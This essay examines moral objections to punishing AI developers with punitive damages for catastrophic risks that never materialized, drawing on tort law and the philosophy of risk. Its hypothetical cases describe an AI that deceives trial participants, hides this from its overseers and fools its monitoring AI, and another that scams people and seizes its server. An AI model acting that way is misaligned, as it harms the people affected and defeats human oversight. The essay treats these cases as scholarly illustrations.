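# Moral objections to punishing AI developers for risks that never materialized

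## The proposal to punish catastrophes that did not happen

The proposal to punish unrealized risk would make companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) pay for disasters they risked but did not cause. Suppose an AI system injures a few people in a way that suggests it could easily have injured millions. Under the proposal, the company would pay for the injuries and also for the risk of the larger disaster. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, has developed the idea since 2024, mainly for American law.

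Weil defends the proposal as a way to make developers careful. The moral objections to it come from older debates about what a wrongdoer owes a victim and how much luck should count in judging anyone, and few of them depend on anything specific to AI. In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil accepted that his change to the law of damages would in principle apply more widely, such as to laboratories doing dangerous virus research.

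### What a money judgment is for

Tort law lets a person sue another private party for a wrong other than a breach of contract. Car accidents, assaults, medical malpractice and defective products can all lead to tort suits. A claimant who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which in theory are large enough to leave the claimant as well off as if the injury had never happened. Courts may also award punitive damages to punish or deter the defendant. American courts reserve these for defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

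Lawyers and philosophers disagree about why a court should order such payments. On the corrective-justice view, private law exists to make wrongdoers repair the losses they wrongfully cause particular victims. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg owes that pedestrian the cost of the injury, and owes nothing to the pedestrians she missed. Retributivists hold that only what a wrongdoer deserves can justify punishment, and that desert also sets its upper limit, so jailing a careless driver for life would be wrong even if it frightened every other driver into taking care. Deterrence theorists justify a sanction by the harm it prevents. They want the driver to pay so that other drivers will expect to pay too and slow down.

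With ordinary compensation, these accounts mostly lead to the same result, and a judge rarely has to choose between them. Punitive damages do require a choice, because they exceed the claimant's loss and so cannot be justified by the need to repair it. A defender has to show either that the defendant deserves to pay more or that the extra payment prevents enough harm to be worth it. Weil relies on deterrence. He told AXRP that in suits against private companies it matters more than compensation, which he called "a happy byproduct".

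### Moving the liability forward

He starts from the premise that training and deploying an advanced AI system exposes people who neither built nor bought it to risk, and that the product's price does not reflect that risk. Economists call this an externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk bear its cost. A developer that expects to pay for every injury its system causes has a financial reason to take precautions, and to wait if it cannot make the system safe enough.

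That reasoning fails for the largest harms. Nobody can sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that leaves no working courts. Even a company whose system killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the victims' families. Weil uses the term "uninsurable risks" for risks of harm so large that neither the developer nor any insurer could pay for it. Other writers agree about the extreme cases, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats it as obvious that no commercial insurer can cover an existential risk. It is less clear how large a smaller harm must be to count as uninsurable. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion, although his own article had used a threshold of $1 trillion. At the $10 million that American regulators typically use as the value of one statistical life, a $10 billion policy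 covers about 1,000 deaths. Weil would start with a low threshold and let a company raise it by showing that it can buy more coverage.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. If the developer must pay for any harm regardless of fault, either disaster would cost it everything it owns, so it has no financial reason to prefer the safer release. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should keep asking whether a developer took reasonable care, since a careful developer then has some hope of escaping liability. Weil's solution to the same problem is to make the developer pay before a disaster happens.

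In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risk after a near miss, an event that caused little or limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe. The victims of a near miss can sue, and the company still has money, so a court can add an amount for that risk to their compensation. In the abstract of his first draft, Weil wrote that he wanted to "pull forward this expected liability into cases of practically compensable harm."

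Before Weil, the economist Robin Hanson had suggested punitive damages that grow by a fixed formula with the number of items a harmful event meets on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told AXRP that the formula seemed fairly arbitrary to him, and that many of the items do not have yes-or-no answers. He would instead have the jury estimate how much uninsurable risk the company created by deploying the system as it did, and how much the precautions that would have prevented the actual injury would also have reduced that risk. The more they would have reduced it, the larger the share of the punitive damages he would impose in that case.

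### The clinical-trial example

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) sets out Weil's standard illustration with figures. An AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug and has trouble recruiting participants honestly. Instead of reporting the difficulty to the people overseeing the trial, it deceives and coerces people into enrolling. It hides this from its human overseers and fools a second AI system, less capable but more trusted, that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

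The system is misaligned, meaning that it pursued its task in a way the people who deployed it did not want. This came to light because it harmed trial participants. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse. Weil allows that this system may have had narrow goals or a short time horizon, and so would never have done more than cheat at recruitment. But he argues that the people who deployed it probably could not have been confident of that beforehand.

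The figures run as follows. There are 100 participants, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The fact finder, usually a jury, also decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with an average harm of $1 trillion. Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability:

0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2,000,000,000

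The court therefore awards $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant on top of the $100,000 in compensation. The defendants pay $2.01 billion in all, and the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation.

The whole award depends on the 0.2%. Weil wants the jury to estimate how high the people who trained and deployed the system should have thought the risk was when they made their decisions, even though everyone at the trial knows that the catastrophe did not happen. The way the system failed is evidence about that, but he warned on AXRP that jurors should not read too much into it, since the developer did not know that the system would fail in this way. He expects each side to bring experts, and he concedes that the estimates will be rough. He can accept that as long as juries do not systematically estimate too high or too low, because developers respond to the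 payment they expect on average. A court that cares about what this particular defendant deserves has less reason to be satisfied with an estimate that is right only on average.

The $1 trillion figure also raises a difficulty, because in almost every American state, damages for a death cover what the survivors lost and what the victim suffered before dying, but not the value of the victim's life to the victim. Weil points out that, read literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since there would be no survivors. He thinks courts would not take the logic that far, but he would rather see legislatures change the statutes.

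Weil described to AXRP another near miss, a failed takeover in which a system scams people online to build up resources and perhaps seizes control of the server it runs on before someone shuts it down. As in the trial, someone is injured and has a reason to sue. If a system comes close to disaster but injures nobody, no one has a tort claim, so Weil's scheme produces no payment.

### How far the proposal departs from existing law

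Weil would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. He thinks claimants could seldom prove either against an AI developer, and he wants punitive damages to be available even where the developer was merely negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, or is liable without fault. In his view, punitive damages exist to correct for compensation that deters too little, and compensation can deter too little whether or not anyone acted badly. One of the main moral objections to his proposal is that it does not require fault.

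Economists support Weil's proposal up to a point. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued some decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. If only one victim in 10,000 ever sues, that suit should cost the defendant enough to account for the rest. Courts have not adopted the idea. Weil concedes that his own version goes further and has no precedent, since courts have not based punitive damages on injuries that never occurred. The difference matters morally because every dollar of the extra award in the economists' case corresponds to a loss that a real person suffered and did not recover, while in the clinical trial nobody suffered any part of the $1 trillion.

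Weil considered a tax on risky AI systems but rejected it because nobody can yet measure how dangerous a system is before it fails. He still likes to describe liability as a "misalignment tax", so it is unclear whether the $2 billion is a price for taking a risk or a punishment. If it is a price, the developer may have done nothing that deserves punishment, yet the court calls the charge a penalty. If it is a punishment, someone has to show that the developer deserves one that large.

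When Weil discusses fairness, he mostly returns to incentives. He acknowledged to AXRP that many lawyers see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, and that punishing a defendant beyond the harm it did, when it was at most negligent, "doesn't sit right with some people." He replied that the rule requiring malice or recklessness makes little economic sense, that courts have not really revisited it in a long time, and that AI gives them a reason to. This will satisfy readers who already think the purpose of punitive damages is deterrence, but he did not try to show that the objectors are wrong about what the defendant deserves. Asked whether criminal law does anything similar, he pointed out that attempted murder carries a longer sentence than assault even when the victim's injuries are the same. The comparison shows that the law sometimes punishes people for harm that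 did not happen, but the attempted murderer, unlike the developer in the clinical trial, meant to kill.

Weil doubts that courts will make the change on their own and thinks legislation is more likely. A statute could also set the rule earlier. On another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he explained that judges can only decide cases as they arrive, so a developer might make its most dangerous decisions before any court had announced the rule.

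Ramakrishnan cites the article under its new title, "Closing the AI Accountability Gap: Strict Liability and Punitive Damages for Advanced Artificial Intelligence", forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. He also cites an unpublished manuscript from July 2026 in which Weil argues for strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. Weil has kept punitive damages in the proposal. When Harvard (2026) announced a talk by Weil for 27 February, it described them as the part of his framework "designed to address uninsurable risks".

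### Other responses to an unrealized risk

Punitive damages are one of four ways a legal system can respond to risks that never materialized, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. Punitive damages depend on a private claimant who has been injured and chooses to sue, and the jury sets the amount afterwards.

With a statutory fine, by contrast, the legislature defines a duty in advance and usually caps the fine, a public authority enforces it, and a breach is enough even if nobody has been harmed. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require developers of the most advanced systems to adopt safety protocols, as Ramakrishnan notes, and fines can attach to such duties. The AI company Anthropic objected that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would penalize companies before any harm occurred, and preferred to hold them responsible for actual catastrophes.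 Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, replied that such liability can do nothing about extinction, and proposed punitive damages for near misses instead.

Criminal charges need a prosecutor, proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for serious offences, proof of a guilty state of mind. A conviction carries a stigma that a civil judgment lacks, and it can send individuals to prison. Some crimes, called endangerment offences, consist of creating a danger whether or not harm follows, so the absence of harm is less of an obstacle in criminal law than in tort law.

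An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In the clinical-trial case, a judge might order the company to withdraw the system, or forbid its use until independent testers have examined it. The order stops conduct without punishing it, though the company can be punished for disobeying. An injunction may cost the company more than a fine would, but the judge needs evidence that the danger continues and need not find that anyone deserves to suffer. Someone who thinks it unjust to punish a developer for a catastrophe that never happened can therefore consistently support an injunction.

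### The decisions in order

A judge deciding the clinical-trial case, or a legislator writing a rule for similar cases, faces a series of decisions, and an early decision can settle some of the later ones.

1. Did the developer wrong anyone by exposing people to a catastrophe that never came? If it did not, the case for punishment has to rest on deterrence alone.
2. Who may claim for that risk, and should 100 trial participants keep $2 billion for a danger that millions of others shared?
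3. Would awards of this kind make developers safer, and by enough to justify them?
4. Must the claimants prove that the developer was at fault?
5. Could the developer have known in advance that it might have to pay such a sum?
6. Should a developer whose equally dangerous system happened to hurt nobody pay nothing?
7. How does the penalty compare with what existing law imposes for similar conduct?
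8. May a court punish one developer for a kind of risk that the whole industry creates?
9. Can a company deserve punishment at all, given that shareholders and employees may bear the cost?
10. If the large award fails on any of these grounds, how else can a court condemn a reckless developer?

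## Deciding whether imposing a risk wrongs anyone

Before a court punishes the developer in the clinical-trial case, it has to say what the punishment is for. Compensation covers the illness of the 100 participants. The other $2 billion is for exposing everyone else to the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Philosophers disagree about whether such exposure does anything to a person at all. Many of them use Judith Jarvis Thomson's term "pure risk" for a risk that never results in harm.

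The debate depends on the difference between harming someone and wronging them. Harming someone means leaving them worse off, while wronging them means treating them in a way they have a right to object to, which may do no damage. Someone who reads a stranger's diary and puts it back unnoticed has probably wronged the stranger without leaving them worse off.

Suppose a developer deploys a system with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The danger extends to all eight billion people, none of them notices, and nothing happens. The risk to each person depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. Weil's example uses an average harm of $1 trillion, which corresponds to 100,000 deaths at $10 million per life. A 0.2% chance of that harm amounts to 200 expected deaths, so if the risk is spread evenly, each person faces a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. If the catastrophe would be human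 extinction, each person faces a 1 in 500 chance. A theory of risk can excuse imposing the smaller risk and condemn imposing the larger, even though the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% in both cases.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

The simplest argument for punishment would be that the developer harmed all eight billion people by exposing them to the risk. Claire Finkelstein (2003) argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* that exposing someone to a risk can itself harm them. Barbara Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, reads her as arguing that the risk is a psychological injury. On that reading, the developer harmed nobody here, because nobody felt anything.

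Some philosophers hold that a risk is harmful in itself, because it frustrates people's preferences or sets back their interest in autonomy. Others claim only that it can have harmful effects, such as distress, and Maheshwari (2021) argues that only the second claim is plausible. Oddly, this implies that a developer that publishes its estimate of the danger may harm millions of people by frightening them, while one that hides the estimate harms nobody. Maheshwari may still be right about harm, but the secretive developer is surely no less blameworthy, so people must have some complaint against it besides harm.

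One could argue that the unnoticed risk was harmful because it frustrated people's desire to be safe, which can happen without their ever finding out. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends this account while admitting that it is widely unpopular. It implies that the developer harmed everyone who did not want to run the risk, and presumably harmed them more the more they minded. But the account seems to count too much as harm. Many people want strangers to keep their promises to one another, and it is hard to believe that these people are worse off each time a stranger in another country breaks one.

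Stephen Perry sets out the opposing view in most detail in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003). He treats a harm as a setback to one of a person's core interests, such as life, health or freedom from pain, compared with how the person stood before. People also have an interest in others not doing things that might injure them, which Perry calls secondary because it matters only as protection against injury. A risk that passes without causing injury, fright or indignity affects only this secondary interest, and he does not think that is a harm. He says anyone who disagrees must give a moral argument for ranking the secondary interest with the core ones, not just point out that the risk set back some interest. Sheila Scheuerman, in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* (2012), also concluded that risk alone sets back no interest. She was considering American suits by people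 who had bought defective products or faced some other danger but had not yet been injured.

Perry had argued earlier that risk cannot be a harm because of its "peculiar epistemic character", meaning roughly that a risk depends on what people know. If the AI system in the clinical trial had only narrow goals, as Weil allows it might have, it could not have caused the catastrophe. The 0.2% would then have measured what its deployers did not know, and the system would never have put anyone's life in danger.

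Thomas Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, considers a drunk driver who narrowly misses an unaware pedestrian. Rowe accepts that the driver plausibly wrongs the pedestrian, but argues that a subjective risk, meaning a probability based on someone's beliefs or evidence, does not harm anyone. Other risks are frequencies, such as the share of workers exposed to a chemical who later fall ill. Matthew Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that imposing a risk of this kind should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if the law requires harm. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so a jury's 0.2% estimate has to be a judgment on the evidence, and Rowe's objection applies rather than Adler's.

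In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) concludes that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases, so its moral importance must lie elsewhere. This seems right for the test case. A court that wanted to punish the developer for harming eight billion people would have to rely on the desire account, which is the weakest of the available accounts.

### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

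Perry argues that an act can violate a right without harming anyone, so he does not infer that the developer did nothing wrong. If someone promises to turn a pirouette at a certain time and doesn't, the broken promise violates a right, even if the person who received the promise never finds out and is not harmed. Similarly, people can have a right that others not endanger them, because respecting it usually helps to keep them from injury. Yehuda Adar and Ronen Perry (a different Perry) go further in *Negligence Without Harm* (2022), arguing that exposing another person to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk wrongs that person whatever comes of it. They find it unfair that the person at risk can only hope to avoid harm. Whether a court may act on such a wrong is a separate question.

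It is harder to say what the wrong consists of. John Oberdiek (2012) argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* that it is the loss of safe options. A trap on a path takes away the option of stepping there safely, even if the walker never learns about it and happens to step elsewhere. A drunk driver likewise takes safe options away from people nearby. Oberdiek is willing to call this loss a "nonmaterial harm", which is why Rowe lists him among those who think risk can harm, but his objection is about freedom and does not depend on injury.

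On this account, the developer probably did not wrong most of the eight billion. Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest does not reduce the autonomy of someone who lives and works in a city. A farmer who had never heard of the clinical trial could safely do the same things after the deployment as before it, and nothing the farmer might have chosen would have changed the danger. Kenneth Simons illustrates the difficulty in his 2018 Jotwell review, *The Morality of Risking*, with a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. The surgeon has plainly wronged the patient, but has not made any particular choice less safe for the patient.

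Oberdiek could answer that death removes all of a person's options, and extinction removes everyone's. But then the complaint is that people might have died, and talking about options adds little. Simons also imagines someone sitting in a chair who intends to stay there. A shot that will kill them only if they sit still removes one option, while a device that will kill them if they move removes all the others. Counting options makes the device worse, though the shot is far more likely to kill this person. Anthony Sebok, in another review for Jotwell, also finds Oberdiek's explanation of how an unnoticed risk reduces autonomy inadequate.

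Adriana Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that some risks are both a wrong and a harm, because they deny the victim's moral status and so damage an interest in dignity. Her argument covers only people who, without the victim's consent, increase a danger because they want the harm to happen. It therefore excludes her example of Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag race track to make the race more exciting but would be devastated if anyone got hurt. She thinks conduct like his can also be wrong, but does not argue for this in the paper. The developer, who only wanted to run a clinical trial, is further from her central case than Martin, who at least wanted the race to be dangerous.

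Rahul Kumar's account fits the developer better. As Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm summarize it in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), Kumar says that a drunk driver has "taken your life in his hands". The driver wrongs pedestrians because they are entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk within acceptable limits, and he has culpably failed to do so. People can reasonably expect the same of a company that deploys an AI system, and if it fell short, it wronged everyone it endangered, whether or not anyone noticed. On this view, a developer that did everything people could reasonably expect wronged nobody, even if some risk remained. Weil therefore cannot rely on Kumar's kind of wrong when he drops the requirement of fault.

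Maheshwari and Nyholm themselves think that imposing a risk wrongs people when it involves unchecked power over them. Their first example is from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 residents slashed the tires of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr. O'Polka, whose wife complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". The cars injured none of the protesters. Maheshwari and Nyholm still see an injustice, because the company could decide how safe the residents would be and the residents could not avoid or contest the decision. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination. In their standard example, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

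An AI developer can dominate people who lose no options, feel no fear and are not the target of any hostile intention, so on this account the developer in the test case probably wronged all eight billion people. This is less certain for people who do not know that they depend on the developer, because Quentin Skinner, whom Maheshwari and Nyholm quote, describes domination partly in terms of awareness of such dependence, and a slave presumably knows about the master.

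A court would have more trouble using domination to set a penalty. The developer had its power before it deployed anything, and its more careful competitors have similar power. If it had cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.02% without answering to anyone, it would still have dominated the same people. Domination is a good reason to put developers under outside control, but it does not explain why the punishment should be 0.2% of $1 trillion. Saad Al-Obaidi's *Infliction of Precarity* (2026) proposes that people have a dignity interest in their capabilities and opportunities, which tort law should protect against persistent and escalated vulnerability to harm. A single deployment that ends without incident is a weak example of persistent vulnerability, and a long series of increasingly capable releases would be a stronger one.

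The gravity of the wrong is easier to judge one person at a time. In the $1 trillion case, the $2 billion penalty comes to 25 cents for each person on Earth, which is also the value of a 1 in 40 million risk to a life valued at $10 million. The developer did very little to each person. In the extinction case, the same calculation gives $20,000 a person, or $160 trillion in all, which no developer could pay. Adding up the amounts makes sense if the aim is to price the danger. It is less obvious that eight billion trivial wrongs add up to one enormous wrong, but a judge who says the developer *deserves* to pay $2 billion has to believe something like that.

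### Which risks people may impose

Driving to work also endangers people who have not agreed to it, and making toast slightly raises the chance that a neighbor will die in a fire. If people have a right not to be exposed to any risk, almost everything anyone does violates somebody's rights. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Anyone who argues that a developer wrongs people by exposing them to risk has to explain why these ordinary activities don't wrong people too.

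In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) examines two solutions to the problem. The first is a threshold, under which a risk violates a right only if it is large enough. The 1 in 500 chance of death in one version of the test case must be over any sensible threshold, but the 1 in 40 million chance in the other is probably under it, which would mean that the risk wrongs no one even though 200 people would be expected to die from it. The second solution lets people impose risks if they compensate everyone they put at risk, so drivers would owe small sums to every pedestrian they pass. Holm finds serious practical problems with both and thinks paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can supply an adequate threshold.

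Weil's penalty resembles the compensation solution in that it charges the developer for the risk and lets it decide whether to go ahead. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* (2005), Handfield and Pisciotta defend a related theory, David McCarthy's, which bases liability on imposing a risk of harm, against objections from Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein that such a theory does not fit negligence law. Even if the theory is right about liability, it supports the $2 billion only as a price for imposing the risk, not as a punishment.

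Courts more often ask whether the defendant took reasonable care. On one common reading, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose testing by outsiders would have halved the 0.2% risk. The test would have been worth 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so a developer that refused to spend $50 million on it was negligent by a wide margin. Fried argues that philosophers who reject this kind of cost-benefit analysis have not produced a working alternative for socially useful but risky conduct. If she is right, a court can say the developer should have done the test, but its reason is about total costs and does not identify anyone with a personal grievance.

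Simons describes Oberdiek's alternative as a test of whether any person, weighing their own benefits and burdens, could reasonably reject the principle that permits the activity. Driving passes fairly easily, because most people who face the danger also use the roads and endanger others. The developer's conduct is harder to justify, because the eight billion people it puts at risk impose no comparable risk on it, and most of them gain nothing from one drug trial. The developer could argue that AI may bring them large benefits in general, but that is a better argument for a widely used assistant than for a system that coerced people into taking a drug.

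Oberdiek replies that Amish farmers who reject modern transport still benefit from a general principle that lets people run risks of that size, so the test should look at all activities with the same risk profile. This might help the developer, but Simons suspects that it brings back the practice of adding up gains across different people, which Oberdiek criticizes. Even if Simons is wrong, the reply works against the developer when the risk is extinction. If companies could each release a system with an independent 0.2% chance of killing everyone, humanity's chance of survival would fall to one half after about 350 releases. Almost anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits that.

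Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, argues that philosophers have spent too much effort on the nature of rights and should look again at the nature of risk. He considers what would happen if things went normally, as well as what is probable. This could matter to a judge, who can learn little from a 0.2% estimate about whether the danger was a freak possibility or something to expect from a system that had already deceived its overseers.

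### Consent and the risk of extinction

Consent would settle whether a risk wrongs someone, since people who freely accept a risk they understand have little ground for complaint. For this reason, Placani sets aside risks that people consent to. But nobody has asked the world's eight billion people to consent to the risks of AI. Using a company's chatbot is not agreeing to a chance of extinction, and many people at risk have never used one. Yet if everyone at risk had a veto, no developer could deploy anything with the slightest chance of causing a worldwide disaster, and nobody could build a virus laboratory.

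Some writers therefore ask what risks a reasonable person would accept, but this leads back to the question of which risks are reasonable. Collective consent through law is more promising. Maheshwari and Nyholm's account implies that a public body with real power to refuse a release would remove much of the complaint, even if some citizens disagreed with its decisions. The California and New York statutes provide only part of this consent, because almost everyone at risk lives elsewhere and has no vote there.

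A risk of extinction is harder to justify than other risks, partly because each person's risk is so large. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a 1 in 500 chance of death for faster medical progress. A healthy child has much less to gain, and if Oberdiek's test gives every person a say, the child's objection is enough to make the risk unjustified.

Extinction may also differ in kind from smaller disasters. A 1 in 500 chance of death gives a person the same individual complaint whether the danger threatens one village or all of humanity, so a theory that compares complaints one by one cannot explain why extinction would be worse. Many people would say it is worse because there would be no later generations. But Fried points out that there can be a wrong to a person only if someone could complain of it, and people who would never have existed cannot. If the loss of the future is part of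 what makes the developer's conduct so serious, none of the eight billion people alive can claim that loss as a personal grievance. A regulator or prosecutor could cite it on behalf of the public, but the 100 trial participants would have to explain why they are entitled to compensation for it.

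## Choosing who may claim and who keeps the money

The 100 participants in the clinical trial can sue for their own illness, and no writer in this debate would object. The difficulty is the other $2 billion. Even if the developer wronged everyone on Earth by exposing them to a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, a judge still has to explain why these 100 people may bring the claim and why they should keep the money.

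### Why a claim belongs to a particular victim

Ernest Weinrib and Jules Coleman first developed corrective-justice accounts of tort law in the 1980s, and they directed much of their argument against economists who see lawsuits as a way to make people careful. Ripstein (2011) restates that argument in *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies*. An economist can work out what payment would lead a developer to take enough precautions, but that calculation doesn't explain why the money should go to the person the developer injured, or why her injury should set the amount. The court could give the same sum to a stranger and the developer would be just as careful next time. If deterrence is all that matters, Ripstein writes, the dispute between the two parties is only "a convenient opportunity to pursue some other purpose."

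Ripstein argues that a plaintiff recovers from the defendant because the defendant wronged her. In the clinical trial, the developer owed each participant reasonable care, so each participant had a right to it. The developer violated that right by failing to take care, and as a result the participant fell ill and lost $100,000. To repair the wrong, the developer pays that participant $100,000. The same two parties are involved at every step, and the loss determines the amount.

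The same reasoning does not support a participant's claim for the catastrophe. The developer may well have failed to take the care it owed to eight billion people, but nobody lost any part of the $1 trillion, so the developer has nothing to repair and nobody to repay. A participant who asks for the $2 billion is relying on losses that other people might have suffered.

A version of this problem arose in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), where a railway's carelessness toward one passenger led to an injury to another who was standing some distance away. The injured passenger, Mrs. Palsgraf, lost. In a passage that Adar and Perry quote, Chief Judge Cardozo required her to show a wrong to herself and "not merely a wrong to some one else". Trial participants have a slightly stronger claim than Mrs. Palsgraf, because the developer endangered them along with everyone else. But each participant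 can complain only about the danger to one person, which accounts for a very small part of the $2 billion.

Weil relies on deterrence, so he can accept that he is using the participants' lawsuit for another purpose. But he then needs a different reason to pay these particular people.

### Whether a tort can be unfinished

Civil recourse theorists agree with Weinrib and Coleman that torts are wrongs to particular people. But while Coleman thinks the wrongdoer owes the victim repair, they think the victim gains a power to hold the wrongdoer accountable in court and may choose not to use it. In a review of *Recognizing Wrongs*, the theory's fullest statement, Oberdiek (2020) points out that civil recourse theorists count injunctions and punitive damages as forms of recourse. They therefore can't reject Weil's award just because it exceeds the victim's loss.

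John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky raise a different objection in *Unrealized Torts* (2002), which considers people who were negligently exposed to a risk of later illness and sued before falling ill. Criminal law punishes some unfinished wrongs, such as attempted murder, but Goldberg and Zipursky argue that tort law has no counterpart. In their view, negligence law requires people to take care not to cause injuries, but doesn't require them to avoid creating risks. They admit that the absence of unfinished torts is hard to explain if the point of tort law is deterrence, and they take this as evidence for their own theory, while Weil would presumably take it as evidence of a gap in the law.

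Their argument allows the clinical-trial suit, because the participants are ill and the tort against them is complete, but it rules out treating the risk of catastrophe as a second, unfinished tort that the participants may add to the first. Oberdiek reports their later view that someone who endangers others without injuring them may deserve moral blame, but that tort law gives nobody the power to sue over the danger. They also think the law should grant the power to sue sparingly, since it leaves defendants vulnerable to whoever holds it. Under Weil's proposal, 100 people would hold that power because of a risk to eight billion.

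How much this should matter to a legislator depends on whether Goldberg and Zipursky are describing tort law or defending it. Oberdiek finds their interpretation persuasive but doubts that they justify the duties they describe, which rest on settled social norms. A reformer can agree that those norms don't yet include a duty and still want to add it. Calnan (2012), in *The Distorted Reality of Civil Recourse Theory*, disputes the description as well. He argues that modern tort law is a patchwork serving both public and private aims, and that Goldberg and Zipursky play down strict liability, which they concede may be a real exception to their account.

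Calnan's criticism is relevant to Weil, who wants strict liability for advanced AI. Strict liability doesn't justify paying a claimant for harm that never happened. A company that blasts rock near a village pays for the windows it breaks, however careful it was, but it doesn't pay the owner of one broken window for every house that a larger explosion would have flattened.

Goldberg and Zipursky would let people who have been exposed to a toxic substance but not yet injured ask a court to make the defendant fund medical monitoring, though they would not treat this as damages for a tort. By analogy, a court might order the AI developer to pay for independent checks on a system that is still in use. This would protect the claimants without giving anyone a windfall. But if the developer had already withdrawn the system, there would be nothing to check.

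### Damages for the risk itself

Christopher Schroeder's 1990 article *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks* belongs to the same tradition as Weinrib's and Coleman's work but ties liability to the risk a person creates. Adar and Perry, citing Schroeder on how to measure damages, explain that under this kind of theory the defendant pays the size of the foreseeable harm multiplied by the increase in its probability, the same calculation that produces Weil's $2 billion.

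Courts already do something similar in "loss of a chance" cases, where a doctor's carelessness reduces a patient's chance of recovery. If a late diagnosis cuts the chance of survival from 40% to 15%, and the patient's death would justify $1 million in damages, the award is 25% of that, or $250,000. Outside such cases, courts nearly always refuse to award damages for risk alone. Michael Buckley's railway employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years while he worked as a pipe fitter. In 1997 the Supreme Court rejected his claims for his fear of cancer and for the cost of medical checks because he had no symptoms.

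Adar and Perry think the law went wrong in Buckley's case, but they would fix it by dropping the requirement of harm rather than by calling risk a harm. Under negligence law, a careless person breaches a duty to someone. If the duty is to keep the risk to that person reasonable, the careless person has breached it, and violated a right, before anyone knows whether an injury will follow. Yet no remedy is available until the injury occurs. Adar and Perry find this incoherent, since a legal duty that nobody can enforce hardly looks like a duty.

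Adar and Perry disagree with Goldberg and Zipursky about what the duty requires. Adar and Perry seem right that the only way to take care not to injure people is to keep the risk down. But Goldberg and Zipursky could accept this and still say that the power to sue should begin only when someone is hurt. Otherwise, if a driver sped past 500 pedestrians, each of them could sue.

Even if Adar and Perry persuaded the legislature to make risk actionable, the 100 participants would not get $2 billion, because each could claim only for his or her own exposure. At 25 cents a person, they could collect $25 in total, while Weil would give each of them $20 million. In the extinction case, at $20,000 a person, they could still collect only $2 million in total.

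Schroeder's approach might justify the total that Weil wants the developer to pay, but it would divide the money among eight billion claimants, and in practice nobody would sue for a share of 25 cents. Adar and Perry also list remedies that don't depend on dividing up the risk, including injunctions, nominal damages, punitive damages and orders to hand over the profit from the wrong. An injunction would suit a danger that everyone shares, because one claimant who wins it protects all the others.

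### Two hundred times the loss

A participant who lost $100,000 receives $20.1 million, while a patient at the hospital next door who faced the same danger of a catastrophe receives nothing. Lawyers call the participant's gain a windfall. The developer has little ground to complain about who receives the money, since it pays the same either way. The other eight billion people do have grounds to complain, because the court used the danger to them to calculate the sum.

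Weil's formula gives each victim a larger windfall when there are fewer victims. He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that a developer that reduces ordinary injuries but not the risk of catastrophe should not expect to pay less in punitive damages, unless it eliminates ordinary injuries altogether. This makes sense as an incentive, but it also means that if the developer halves the expected number of injured people while the catastrophic risk stays the same, each injured person can expect to collect twice as much.

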